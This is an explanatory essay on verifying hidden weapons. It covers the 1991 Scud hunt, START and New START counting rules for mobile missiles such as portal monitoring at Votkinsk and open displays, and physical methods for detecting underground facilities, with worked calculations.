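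Unlike the pilots, the inspectors had Iraqi declarations, access on the ground and months to work. They could verify the destruction of individual launchers, and they were uncovering nuclear sites the bombers had missed. But they could not show that Iraq's declaration was complete. "We don't know if undeclared missiles are out there," Timothy Trevan, a spokesman for the inspectors, told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

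### Did the hunt reduce the number of launches?

As the claims of destroyed launchers lost credibility, officials proposed a different measure of success. Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams said in June 1992 that the real question was whether the coalition had slowed or discouraged the launches. An earlier Air Force report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, claimed that air attacks had "dramatically reduced" the frequency of launches but conceded that the attacks never fully stopped them.

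Iraq's launch rate fell after the first week. By Rosenau's count, Iraq fired 33 missiles that week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. But the rate rose again during those 36 days, which the average doesn't show. The Survey gives totals for the first and last twelve days of the missile campaign, and subtracting them from the overall totals gives the figures for the days in between.

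| Period | All launches | Launches a day | At Israel | At other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 days | 50 | 4.2 | 27 | 23 |
| About 16 days between | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Last 12 days | 28 | 2.3 | 9 | 19 |

The daily rate of Scud launches fell by about 85% and then nearly quadrupled, although the coalition never scaled back the hunt. The later rise suggests that the Iraqis adapted, or that something other than the hunt caused much of the fall.

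The Survey argues that the hunt roughly halved the number of launches. It compares 1991 with 1988, when Iraq fired almost 200 missiles at Iranian cities and Iran did not try to attack the launchers. Iraq probably had 30% more missiles to fire in 1991, so if launches rise in proportion to the stock of missiles, its weekly rate should have been 1.3 times the 1988 rate. It was 0.66 times that rate, or about half the predicted level.

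The two campaigns followed much the same course, which weakens this argument. In 1988, too, launches dropped sharply after about two weeks and later recovered, although nobody was hunting the launchers. The most likely reason is that crews used up the missiles, warheads and fuel near their launch sites and had to wait for more. The Survey argues that air power would have made resupply harder in 1991. That is plausible, but it makes the estimate of one-half hard to defend, because nobody knows how much of the delay came from bombing and how much from ordinary logistics. The DIA made a similar comparison more cautiously. It thought the hunt might have contributed to the decline but did not consider the figures conclusive, partly because Iraq had different aims in the two wars.

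Other evidence suggests that the hunt did make launching harder. Iraqi crews fired 40 of their first 42 missiles in salvos, but 27 of the last 39 singly. The change helped the defenders, because salvos could have overwhelmed the Patriot interceptors protecting cities and bases. From 14 February, Iraq also fired at a Saudi military base from a new area just north of Baghdad, much closer to its presumed missile stocks. The Survey interprets both changes as effects of pressure from aircraft, though a shortage of missiles in the old launch areas could also explain them. The crews' avoidance of daylight is more convincing evidence, because they plainly gave up most of the day for fear of the aircraft.

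It is harder to find any effect from the special forces. They searched only the west, from which Iraq fired at Israel, because large numbers of Iraqi troops kept them out of the south. Rosenau writes that after the first week Iraq fired at Israel and at the Arab states at roughly the same rate, whether or not special forces were in the launch area. The table partly supports him. Launches at other targets dropped from 23 to four even though no teams were on the ground in the south. In the last twelve days, however, those launches recovered to 19, while launches at Israel recovered only to nine.

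The DIA thought the western figures "especially telling". After the second week, Iraq managed only about four launches a week from the area where the hunt was most intense. But aircraft patrolled the west as well, so the low rate is evidence for the effect of the whole campaign there, not of the ground teams in particular. Iraq may also have had its own reasons for changing targets. General Peter de la Billière, the senior British commander, claimed that the teams had kept Iraqi crews from getting close enough to Israel to fire effectively, but the nine late launches make that hard to accept in full.

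The political case for the hunt is stronger. Israel's policy was to retaliate for attacks on its territory, and its public was demanding retaliation. Rosenau concludes that committing elite troops and the best available aircraft appears to have persuaded the Israeli government that it did not need to act. The United States was also sending Patriot batteries, sharing intelligence and applying diplomatic pressure, so no one can say how much the hunt contributed. But Israel stayed out of the war and the coalition held together, even though Iraq was still firing missiles in its last days.

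## How START made mobile missiles countable

United Nations inspectors in Iraq never knew whether Iraq had declared all its launchers, and the United States had a larger version of this problem with the Soviet Union. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed on 31 July 1991, limited each of them to 1,100 warheads on mobile intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). To check that limit, each side had to count missiles that the other had built to be hard to find.

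Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count each mobile missile as it left the factory, give it a permanent number, restrict where its owner could keep it, and verify its destruction at the end of its life. The Congressional Research Service describes the result as "something of a 'cradle-to-grave' monitoring regime". The negotiators did not try to make the missiles easy to find, and a Soviet crew could still drive its launcher into a forest and cover it.

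### What satellites could not tell

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union began deploying two mobile ICBMs, the road-mobile SS-25, which carried one warhead, and the rail-mobile SS-24, which carried ten. American analysts estimated how many the Soviet Union was building by watching the factories by satellite. According to the Congressional Research Service, these estimates were uncertain because satellites could not watch a factory all the time and because the factories were so busy that it was hard to tell vehicles carrying missiles from other traffic.

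An error in the estimate could have been dangerous even if the United States had counted every launcher at every base. A launcher can fire more than once, so a state with hidden spare missiles could reload during a war. It could also abandon the treaty and quickly bring hidden missiles and launchers into service, which arms controllers call breakout.

START therefore limited spares as well as deployed weapons. Under the treaty's articles, as reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, each side could keep no more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers and 110 spare mobile launchers. Each side also promised not to build or test any system for rapid reloading. These measures limited the potential for breakout but did not eliminate it.

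The United States had no mobile ICBMs in service, so it had little to offer in return for access to Soviet factories. To persuade the Soviet Union to accept monitors, it classed its Peacekeeper missile as a mobile type, although it never put one on a mobile launcher. It then designated a "final assembly area" at the plant that made the missile's first stage, which gave Soviet monitors an American factory to watch.

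### The exit at Votkinsk

Soviet workers assembled the SS-25 at a plant in Votkinsk, a city west of the Ural Mountains. American monitors were already there when START was signed, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. That treaty banned a class of shorter-range missiles, including the mobile SS-20, which had also come from Votkinsk. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages, so the United States wanted to check that the plant had stopped making the SS-20.

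The two sides agreed that each could keep monitors outside one of the other's missile plants. Under this practice, known as portal monitoring, resident inspectors continuously watch everything large enough to matter that leaves through the portal, the plant's exit for large cargo. An official history by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that carried out these inspections, credits the INF Treaty with introducing the practice to arms control between the two countries.

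START monitors used the method to count missiles that the Soviet Union was allowed to build, whereas INF monitors had used it to look for a banned missile. Final assembly is a good place to count because every complete missile has to pass through it. Under Article III, a new missile came under the treaty's limits when it first left the factory, which was also when the monitors saw it.

The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, as published by the US State Department, allowed a team of up to 30 monitors at each plant, with small temporary additions for construction, maintenance and changes of staff. At least two had to speak the host's language. The monitors had much the same personal immunity as diplomats, and their own government paid for their lodging and for running the equipment. They could not take photographs themselves, but if they had a question about an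 object, they could have a host official take two instant photographs of it, one for each side.

A separate annex, the US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal*, lists what each side could install. The American list included:

- loops of wire in the road and infrared beams across it, to register an approaching vehicle;
- more infrared beams and video cameras, to measure the vehicle's length;
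- scales, which the host supplied, to weigh road vehicles;
- traffic lights and barriers, to hold a vehicle while the monitors checked it;
- cameras with motion detection along the perimeter, and sensors and seals on the gates;
- devices to authenticate the data that reached the operations center.

The Soviet list for the American plant was similar, but it added a cable laid in two parallel lines along the perimeter fence, in sections of up to 500 meters. If someone disturbed the fence, the cable would signal where to the operations center.

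### Which vehicles the monitors could examine

A missile plant sends out many vehicles that have nothing to do with missiles, and its owner has military and commercial secrets to protect. The negotiators therefore used size to decide which vehicles the monitors could examine. They defined a reference cylinder for each side. For a missile that traveled in a launch canister, as the SS-25 did, the cylinder was 90% as long and 90% as wide as the shortest canister that could hold the missile without its front section. Both sides used the SS-25's cylinder for all Soviet mobile ICBMs that existed in 1991.

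An object counted as large enough to hold a missile only if each of its dimensions was at least 97% of the specified value. If the specified length were 20 meters, the minimum would be 19.4 meters, so a truck with a 19-meter cargo space could leave without further examination, however wide or tall the space was.

Another annex, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, sets out the procedure at the gate. At the ordinary road exits, the monitors only measured vehicles, letting the small ones go and sending the large ones to the portal. At least 30 minutes before a large vehicle or object reached the portal, a Soviet escort had to tell the monitors whether it contained a missile. If it did, the escort gave the number and type in writing.

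The monitors could then look inside the vehicle, measure the canister at points the escort chose, and read its serial number. They had no right to open the canister, but Article III treated it as containing a missile once it left the plant. If the Soviet Union had sent out an empty canister and declared it full, it would have used up part of its own allowance.

When the host declared that a large vehicle held no missile, its escort had to satisfy the monitors that this was true, using a method the escort chose from an agreed list.

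The size rule left one gap, because a bare first stage is much shorter than a complete missile in its canister and could fit in a truck that the monitors at Votkinsk had no right to search. The treaty tried to close this gap by forbidding plants to ship a first-stage motor with its nozzle attached, except as part of an assembled stage or missile. But the monitors could search for such motors only five times a year, and only at plants making mobile missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The SS-25 had a single warhead, so producing it did not make a plant subject to these searches.

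To exploit the gap, the Soviet Union would have needed a second, secret plant to finish the missiles. START's inspection protocol allowed "suspect-site" inspections to look for secret assembly, but only at facilities on an agreed list, at plants that later began making missiles of similar size, and at plants where portal monitoring had ended. The United States could not use this right to inspect an odd building that its satellites spotted elsewhere.

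### A permanent number for each missile

Every mobile ICBM had to carry a permanent, unique identifier so that inspectors could tell one missile from another. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines it as a production number that the owner applied with its own technology and could not repeat. An SS-25 built before the treaty carried the number only on its canister. For a newer one, the owner had to mark both the canister and the first stage and declare which numbers went together. The owner could not change the numbers afterward.

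Before a new missile went through the portal, the host gave the monitors its identifying number, which then went into a shared database. The US State Department's *Notification Protocol* specifies that when the owner reported a change in the data on its mobile missiles, the notice had to include this number. During a later inspection, the Americans could check the number on a canister against the database to see whether the missile belonged at that base.

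These were ordinary serial numbers, so a state could have painted the same one on two canisters, and an inspector who saw only one canister would not have noticed. For a missile built at a monitored plant, however, the duplicate would have had to leave the plant without the monitors seeing it. The reliability of the serial numbers therefore depended on the factory count.

Numbers on both the canister and the first stage also made it harder to put a different missile in a registered canister. But inspectors could read the first-stage number only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if workers removed the missile to destroy it. A state might therefore hide a swap for years, although it would risk exposure when it scrapped the missile.

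### Where the missile could live

After leaving Votkinsk, an SS-25 could go only to certain declared places. In storage, it had to stay well away from the launchers that might fire it, while at a base it was kept with a launcher in a "restricted area", a small compound inside a much larger "deployment area". The main limits are in Articles IV and VI of the treaty.

| What the rule covered | Limit |
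|---|---|
| Restricted area | 5 sq km and 10 launchers |
| Deployment area | 125,000 sq km, with one base |
| Spare missiles at a base | 2 of each type based there |
| Distance from a missile storage site to a deployment area for the same type | At least 100 km |
| Time in transit | 30 days |
| Time to move a launcher to a new base | 25 days |
| Launchers away from their compounds for such moves | 15% of the force or 5, whichever was greater |

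The difference between restricted areas and deployment areas made it possible to count the launchers without exposing them to attack. A deployment area could be 25,000 times as large as a restricted area, and larger than the part of western Iraq where coalition aircraft had searched for Scuds that winter. A launcher could leave its compound on routine movements and go anywhere within the deployment area, where its mobility would make it hard for an attacker to track. It then returned to one of a limited number of known compounds, where it could be counted.

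The treaty also barred the garages in a restricted area from having room for more launchers than were declared there. Satellites can measure a building even if they cannot see through its roof, so an extra garage would have been a visible sign of cheating, even when empty.

Like the 1972 agreements, START prohibited concealment that would interfere with verification by satellites and other national technical means (NTM). But Article IX exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas". This exemption allowed a state to hide its launchers from attack without breaking the treaty.

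### Opening the roofs on request

Satellites could not count launchers that stayed under cover, so START required open displays, in which the owner brought mobile launchers into view on request. The United States could name a group of restricted areas at one base. Within 12 hours, the crews there had to open the garage roofs and either park the launchers beside the garages or move them halfway out. The launchers had to stay in view until 18 hours after the request, which gave satellites at least six hours to count them.

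Each side could make seven such requests a year, and could name the same base no more than twice. The seven also had to cover displays of rail-mobile missiles and bombers. Each request could cover at most 10% of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers, so the United States could have seen up to 70% of the SS-25 force over a year if it had used all seven on that missile.

That restriction barely hindered a verifier, who could check different bases at different times, but it made each display almost useless to an attacker, who would see only a tenth of the force.

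The displays could not prove that a base had no extra launchers. Twelve hours was long enough to drive one away, and launchers already on patrol did not have to return. But a crew leaving in a hurry would have had to use roads that American satellites might be watching, and the Soviet Union could not know in advance which base the Americans would choose. Open displays therefore made it risky to keep extra launchers at a declared base, although they provided no information about launchers that stayed elsewhere.

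### When the whole base drove away

A large exercise offered a better chance to cheat. If dozens of launchers left several bases and returned over the following weeks, a few extra might have returned with them. Article XIII therefore allowed no more than two exercise dispersals in any two calendar years, each lasting up to 30 days. The owner had to report the start within 18 hours and the end within eight hours. During an exercise, the other side could not request a display or make routine inspections at the bases involved.

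Inspectors could visit a base after an exercise. They had to name the base within 48 hours of notice that the exercise had ended, or within four hours of landing in the country if that came sooner. Under the inspection protocol, the host then had nine hours to get them there. A team of up to ten could spend 24 hours at the base, or 32 if the host agreed, and could stop any vehicle from leaving until they had examined it or decided not to. They counted the launchers and missiles that had returned, added those still away, and checked the total against the declared number. They could also read the identifiers.

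In a crisis, either side could suspend most of these rules. Article XIV allowed "operational dispersals" of any size and length, and an agreed statement reserved them for crises in which a state feared for the survival of its forces. Inspections, displays and notifications about the forces could stop, except for notifications about missile test launches. The right to inspect resumed four days after the dispersing side reported the end of the dispersal, and the other side could request up to two extra displays in the following month.

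This exception was a sensible concession to secure the treaty. A state required to reveal its launchers during a crisis would have had reason to fear an attack on them, and would probably never have agreed to count them in peacetime. However, the verifier might get no new information until the crisis ended.

### Leaving the count

An SS-25 stayed in the count until the Soviet Union launched it or destroyed it by an agreed procedure. The rules were stricter than those for missiles in silos or on submarines, which the owner could disable in its own way. The owner had to eliminate a mobile missile at a declared site, where the other side could send up to 20 inspectors. After a test flight, it also had to destroy the empty canister, in the open if the canister stayed at the test range or base.

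Without these rules, a state could have announced that it was scrapping 50 missiles and then hidden them in a warehouse. The factory count would have shown that the missiles had been built, but not whether they still existed.

### What a random check can catch

All these rules mattered most if inspectors could expect to notice cheating by checking only part of the force. Suppose that a state has 200 missiles at its bases and 20 of them are not in the database. Inspectors choose 30 at random and read their serial numbers. The chance that the first missile is registered is 180/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also registered is 179/199, and so on through 30 missiles:

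P(no violation found) = (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (151/171) ≈ 0.03

The inspectors therefore have about a 97% chance of finding at least one unregistered missile, although they check only 15% of the force. With ten checks, the chance would be about 66%. A small violation can easily go unnoticed. If only two of the 200 missiles were unregistered, 30 checks would have about a 28% chance of finding at least one of them.

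The calculation assumes that every missile is equally likely to be inspected, but inspectors can check only the missiles at the bases they visit. Suppose the 200 missiles are spread evenly over ten bases and the state keeps all 20 extra ones at a single base. Inspectors who visit three bases at random and check ten missiles at each still check 30 missiles, but they have only a 30% chance of visiting the base with the extra missiles. A cheating state therefore gains by concentrating the extra missiles, although it then risks losing all of them if inspectors choose that base.

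The method fails if the state keeps the extra missiles away from every base that inspectors can visit, for example in an undeclared warehouse. Every missile at the bases is then registered, so the chance of finding a violation is zero whether inspectors check 30 missiles or all of them.

The factory count can reveal this kind of cheating because it covers missiles before their owner can hide them. Suppose monitors have counted 230 missiles leaving the plant since production began, and the owner has fired or destroyed 30 under the treaty's rules. The database should list 200. If it lists 180, the verifier knows that 20 are missing, even without knowing where they are. Some proposals for counting AI chips as they leave the factory use the same reasoning.

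The factory count misses missiles built at plants the monitors do not know about and missiles built before the monitors arrived. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 in 1985, three years before INF monitoring began in 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before START took effect and worried that some might be hidden.

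A state that hides missiles still has to maintain them, and to use them in a war it would also need launchers and trained crews. Inspectors may find the missiles if the state brings them to a declared base for any of this, and satellite images may reveal the construction if it builds separate facilities. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the system would not have stopped a determined effort to hide some missiles, but would have made it harder and riskier. That judgment seems fair, especially since nobody can calculate the chance of finding a secret warehouse without knowing whether there is one.

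### What New START dropped and kept

START expired on 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, on 8 April 2010, and it took effect the following February. The negotiators wanted a cheaper and simpler system and removed several of the rules specific to mobile missiles.

American monitors left Votkinsk in early December 2009, just before START expired, and New START did not allow them back. Russia had withdrawn its own monitors from the United States years earlier, when the Americans stopped making motors for the Peacekeeper. New START also ended the separate limits on mobile missiles and their spares, the notices about exercise dispersals, and the inspections after those dispersals.

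New START kept the ban on interfering with national technical means of verification and extended unique identifiers to every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber that it covered. The treaty's database had to show which items were at each facility, and inspectors could check it by reading the identifiers. Instead of allowing portal monitoring, Russia had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory.

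In 2011 the Congressional Research Service summarized three objections from American critics. The United States could no longer count new missiles independently. Russia supplied the serial numbers, so the United States could not be sure that each one was unique. And without notices or inspections after an exercise, Russia might bring extra missiles into a deployment area along with the returning launchers.

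Supporters replied that Russia was adding six or seven missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had produced dozens a year in the 1980s. They also argued that the United States had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years, and that any the Soviet Union had hidden before START would by then be old and poorly maintained. Ellen Tauscher, a senior State Department official, conceded that the United States would not have "the same kind of oversight" of Votkinsk but argued that the other measures would be enough.

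The two sides also disagreed about inspections. New START allowed 18 a year, while START had allowed 28 under its three main annual quotas. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that the figures were equivalent because ten of the new inspections each achieved as much as two old ones. It added that inspectors now had only 35 Russian sites to inspect, compared with 70 across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START. It quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, as saying there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year".

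Mullen's claim holds only if each of the ten combined inspections counts twice. That gives 0.8 inspections per site a year, compared with 0.4 under START. If each visit counts once, the new figure is about 0.5, an increase of roughly a quarter. The critics' main point applies either way, because even daily visits to all 35 sites would not reveal a missile in an undeclared warehouse.

The supporters' best argument was the low rate of production. At six or seven missiles a year, Russia would have had to divert its entire output for about three years to hide 20, and the lack of new missiles at its bases would have been hard to miss. But the United States would now depend mainly on satellites and Russian notices to know whether production was still low. It had been uncertain about Soviet production in the 1980s despite its satellites, although a slower factory is easier to watch. The argument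 was reasonable in 2010, but its strength depended on continued inspections and a fairly recent inventory.

### After the suspension and the expiry

Neither condition still holds. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, though it said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. It stopped supplying the data and notices the treaty required, and the United States later withheld its own in response. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

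When the treaty expired, the United States lost its last legal right to read serial numbers at Russian bases or to receive notice of new missiles leaving Votkinsk. The duty not to conceal forces from satellites also ended. A voluntary promise to respect the old limits, such as the one President Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025, would not restore these rights. A separate 1988 agreement requires notice of long-range missile launches, but it does not cover missiles that stay in storage.

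The United States still has its satellites and the records it collected under the two treaties. The Congressional Research Service expected the START data to remain useful for as long as both countries kept the same weapons in service. Russia has since replaced most of its SS-25s with newer missiles from Votkinsk, and American monitors have not counted missiles at the plant's exit since 2009. If Russia had kept adding six or seven missiles a year, it would have built about 40 since the last inspections, and the actual number may be higher. American analysts must again estimate that number largely from outside the factory, as they did before 1988.

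## The signs that reveal an underground site and its purpose

Analysts can see a missile factory's buildings from outside, but at a tunnel complex they can see only the entrances and whatever the owner has to build nearby, bring in or take out. Digging reveals that a site exists and roughly how big it is, but most clues to its purpose appear only after it starts operating.

The United States has monitored underground sites since the early Cold War, according to the National Security Archive's *Underground Facilities* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. This monitoring became more urgent after 1991, when precision bombing in Iraq convinced many states that buildings above ground were no longer safe. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (1999), Happer, Cornwall and colleagues in JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed for DARPA, the Pentagon's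 research agency, the methods of finding and studying underground sites. They agreed with the warning in almost every earlier report that there were "no silver bullets".

### Roads, portals and spoil

The simplest way to build underground is to dig a pit, put a structure in it and cover it with earth. Sepp (2000), in *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a paper for the US Air Force's Air War College, wrote that these "cut-and-cover" sites go down perhaps 30 meters and make up the vast majority of underground facilities. Satellites can photograph the floor plan until the builders cover the pit, so an analyst who looks later has to find it in old images.

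A tunneled site never exposes its layout in this way, because the crew cuts a tunnel entrance into a hillside and works inward. But the crew still needs a road that can carry heavy trucks, housing, electricity, and either explosives or a tunnel-boring machine, which has a rotating cutting head as wide as the tunnel. Crews usually keep explosives in a small building well away from everything else, so the building is fairly easy to recognize from above. Few companies make large boring machines, and a state that imports one leaves a record with the seller, the shipper and customs.

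The hardest thing to hide is usually the spoil, the rock that comes out. Suppose that a crew digs 1 kilometer of tunnel with a cross-section of 50 square meters, about enough for two lanes of trucks:

1,000 m × 50 m² = 50,000 cubic meters of solid rock

Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces. If 50,000 cubic meters of rock expands by half, the crew has to remove 75,000 cubic meters, or 7,500 loads for a truck that carries 10 cubic meters. That much rubble would cover a soccer field to a depth of about 10 meters.

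Digging faster shortens the work but increases daily truck traffic. Sepp says the machines that dug the Channel Tunnel advanced about 50 meters a day. At that rate, the crew would finish the kilometer in 20 days and send out 375 truckloads a day. A crew that advanced only 5 meters a day by blasting would send out fewer than 40 truckloads a day but would need 200 days.

An analyst can reverse the calculation by measuring the heap in stereo images and dividing by 1.5. The result is approximate. A heap of 75,000 cubic meters came from about 58,000 cubic meters of tunnel if the rock expanded by 30%, or about 44,000 if it expanded by 70%. The crew may also have used some of the rock to build roads or hauled it elsewhere, so the true volume may be larger than either figure.

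Analysts cannot infer the shape of the space from the size of the heap. The same 50,000 cubic meters could have come from a hall 12 meters wide, 14 meters high and 300 meters long. Sepp cites a study by the American research organization MITRE that recommended roughly this width and height as the maximum for a chamber built to survive a nuclear attack.

The portal's location also gives little indication of where the hall is. According to Sepp, an entrance tunnel 500 times as long as it is wide should fully absorb the blast of an explosion at its mouth. For a tunnel 4.9 meters wide, that is about 2.4 kilometers, so the hall could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 19 square kilometers around the portal. Sepp cites a water project near Boston, where crews were boring some 27 kilometers of tunnel 60 to 120 meters down and expected to remove about 650,000 cubic meters of rock for the tunnel alone.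 Apart from the shafts, nothing on the surface showed the tunnel's route.

### Ground movement measured by radar

Tunneling can make the ground above it sink. Happer and colleagues report that pipeline tunnels a few meters wide and up to a few tens of meters deep typically lower the surface by 1 to 10 centimeters. The sinking continues long after the crew has moved on. At Willington Quay in England, a tunnel 4.25 meters wide and about 13 meters down in clay had lowered the surface by 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and by 8 centimeters after 504 days.

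Radar satellites can measure such movements by passing over the same place twice on nearly the same path. On each pass, the radar records the phase of the returning wave, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle. If the ground has moved away from the satellite by a distance d, the wave travels 2d farther, and the phase changes by:

Δφ = 4πd/λ

Here λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 5.6 centimeters, a movement of 2.8 centimeters produces one full cycle, so the settlement at Willington Quay would have produced almost three cycles for a radar looking straight down. Because the ground keeps sinking for months, a satellite can still record a change if it takes its first image after the digging has finished.

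Engineers have since applied the technique widely. *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment* (2020) presents software that automatically finds such movements in satellite data. *Probabilistic framework for infrastructure deformation anomaly warning using InSAR observations* (2026) cites studies of buildings above new tunnels and of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in the years before it collapsed.

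These engineers knew where to look, and buildings and dams reflect radar steadily from one pass to the next. Vegetation moves and grows between passes, which makes the phase much harder to compare. The settlement that Happer and colleagues describe also occurs in soil fairly close to the surface, while a hall under 200 meters of solid granite may cause no measurable sinking. At such a site, radar is probably more useful for showing where trucks, new roads and spoil have disturbed the surface.

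### What a working site needs from outside

Sepp writes that most underground facilities depend on outside connections for electricity, water, sewage, ventilation and communications. An owner can close a site off and run it on internal supplies, but only for a limited time.

Happer and colleagues rated power lines among the most promising things to study. They heard about airborne magnetic sensors that could trace cables buried as deep as 100 meters. Once the line is found, a small device on or near it can record the current, which shows when the site is busy. Some machines distort the current's waveform in recognizable ways, so the record may also indicate what sort of equipment is inside. An owner can do without a power line by running generators, but these need fuel deliveries and an exhaust.

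Heat is hard to avoid because machines in a factory or a data center turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and rock conducts heat away too slowly to absorb a large load for long. Removing 1 megawatt with air that leaves 10°C warmer than it entered takes about 80 cubic meters of air per second. A satellite's infrared sensor may detect the warm vent where the air comes out, or warm ground above a shallow pipe.

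Hot air also makes the view behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer 3 kilometers from a vent could easily detect the shimmer with a lens only 6 centimeters wide, if the background was 10 kilometers away. From above, the background is just a few meters behind the vent and hardly appears to move, so the method works only from near the ground.

Exhaust air and waste water can carry traces of the materials inside. Some of these, including uranium compounds, fluoresce in sunlight, absorbing light and emitting it again at a longer wavelength. Reflected sunlight hides the glow at most wavelengths, but little sunlight arrives in certain narrow bands of the spectrum. Happer and colleagues proposed filters that would pass only light in those bands. They found the idea promising but noted that it had been little studied. A site that filters its exhaust well would leave much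 less to detect.

The people at a site create signs too. Guards need fences, gatehouses and barracks, while staff need buses or parking. Operators communicate with headquarters, and even if they use only cables, someone has to dig a trench to lay them. Each of these signs is common by itself, but they become informative in combination, for instance when a guarded road and a large power line both end at a hillside with no visible factory.

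### Vibration and electromagnetic sensing

Pumps, fans and generators shake the rock around them, many at characteristic frequencies. Geophones, simple instruments that measure ground vibration, can detect the vibrations, and three or more can locate the source by triangulation.

The distance at which a geophone can detect a machine underground depends on how quickly the ground absorbs the vibration. Happer and colleagues focused mainly on frequencies between 10 and 250 hertz (cycles per second). At 250 hertz, the wavelength is about 2 meters in soil and 20 meters in solid rock. They assumed that a wave can travel 10 to 30 wavelengths near the surface before it becomes too weak to record reliably. To record a 250-hertz vibration, a geophone must therefore be within 20 to 60 meters of the machine in soil, or 200 to 600 meters in rock.

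Lower-frequency vibrations travel farther but give a less precise position. At 10 hertz, the wavelength in rock is 500 meters, so a searcher might record the vibration several kilometers away and still not know which part of the mountain it came from. The source's depth is harder to determine than its position on the map, especially if all the sensors are on one side of it.

Boring machines are exceptionally noisy. In one test, a laser aimed at the ground detected a 1-megawatt machine working about 50 meters below the surface. If a 1-kilowatt fan put the same share of its power into the rock, it would shake the ground only about one thirty-second as much, because motion grows with the square root of power. Vibration sensing is therefore most useful during construction, when tracking the machine would reveal the tunnel's route.

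A laser can measure vibrations from a distance, but turbulent air adds noise. In Happer and colleagues' comparison, the laser's noise was about 30 times that of a geophone in the best conditions and 300 to 1,000 times in turbulent daytime air. They considered the method impractical for measuring the ground from more than a fraction of a kilometer away, although it worked better on exhaust stacks, which vibrate more strongly.

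In seismic imaging, the searcher sets off an explosion or shakes the ground with a machine, then records the waves that reflect from structures below. This can show the size and shape of a hall even when it is silent, but it is hard to do secretly. In one scheme that Happer and colleagues mention, an aircraft would drop hidden geophones over a site and later drop small bombs to generate the waves. The occupants would have no time to respond, but they would know that someone was searching the site.

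Low-frequency electromagnetic waves offer another way to look for cavities, because air conducts electricity differently from rock. How far the waves penetrate depends on the skin depth, the distance over which the ground weakens them to about 37% of their original strength:

δ ≈ 500 × √(ρ/f) meters

ρ is the ground's electrical resistivity in ohm-meters, and f is the frequency in hertz. At 1,000 hertz, the skin depth is 500 meters in rock with a resistivity of 1,000 ohm-meters, but less than 90 meters in wetter chalk with a resistivity of 30 ohm-meters.

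Even when the waves penetrate far enough to reach a small, deep tunnel, it changes them very little. Happer and colleagues report a rule from mineral exploration that surveyors can detect a structure from up to about three times its diameter away. A contractor did better in tests, locating a mine tunnel in Alaska 2.5 meters wide and 25 meters down, but the contractor already knew the tunnel was there. The method also needed a detector every 4 meters, and groundwater could disrupt it. Ground-penetrating radar, which uses much higher frequencies, has an even shorter range. Sepp gives about 4.5 meters in sand and says the radar fails completely in wet clay.

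Electrical machinery also produces a magnetic field, which a searcher can measure without transmitting anything. But the field of a simple source falls with the cube of distance, so at twice the distance it is one-eighth as strong. Happer and colleagues thought detection might be possible at about a kilometer, but considered the prospects uncertain because they did not know how strong the fields around real facilities were.

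### The gravity of an empty tunnel

A cavity has less mass than the rock it replaced, so gravity above it is very slightly weaker. An owner can't shield a site against this measurement. For a long horizontal tunnel, Butler (1980), in *Microgravimetric Techniques for Geotechnical Applications*, a report for the US Army, gives a formula that reduces to this directly overhead:

Δg = 2πGΔρR²/z

G is the gravitational constant, Δρ is the difference in density between the rock and the air in the tunnel, R is the tunnel's radius, and z is the depth of its center. For a tunnel with a radius of 5 meters, 200 meters down in rock of 2,500 kilograms per cubic meter:

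Δg = 2π × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × 2,500 × 5² / 200 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², or about 13 microgals

One microgal is roughly a billionth of normal gravity. Butler put the practical detection threshold for a careful survey at 10 microgals, so this tunnel is just detectable in theory, but the corrections a surveyor has to make can easily be larger than the signal.

Raising the gravimeter by about 4 centimeters changes the reading as much as the tunnel does, so the surveyor needs an accurate height for every station. Hills and valleys also affect the reading. If two stations differ in height by 10 meters, an error of 20 kilograms per cubic meter (less than 1%) in the assumed density of the rock between them produces an error of about 8 microgals. This is a serious problem on a mountain, where a state is most likely to dig.

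Geology creates an ambiguity that better instruments cannot remove. The formula depends on the product of Δρ and R², so different combinations of density contrast and radius can give the same result. A long zone of slightly porous rock with a radius of 50 meters and a density 25 kilograms per cubic meter below its surroundings would produce the same 13 microgals at the same depth, and the readings to either side would also match. Butler shows three quite different arrangements of soil and rock that would all produce the same gravity profile.

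Surveyors usually reduce such ambiguity by first limiting the probable shape, depth and density of the target, as *Mobile and remote inertial sensing with atom interferometers* (2013) explains. They can take these from the plans for a water main, but someone searching for a secret site may have to estimate them from only a portal and a heap of rock.

The survey would also take a long time. In the example, the weakening of gravity falls to half its maximum at 200 meters to either side of the tunnel, so readings every 100 meters might be enough to show it. Covering the 19 square kilometers around the portal in Sepp's example would then take about 1,900 readings. Sepp allows up to half an hour for each, so the work could take up to 950 hours, on ground that the owner may be guarding. Surveying from the air is faster but far less sensitive. Happer and colleagues put the accuracy from a moving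 aircraft or car at about 1,000 microgals, roughly 75 times the signal from this tunnel.

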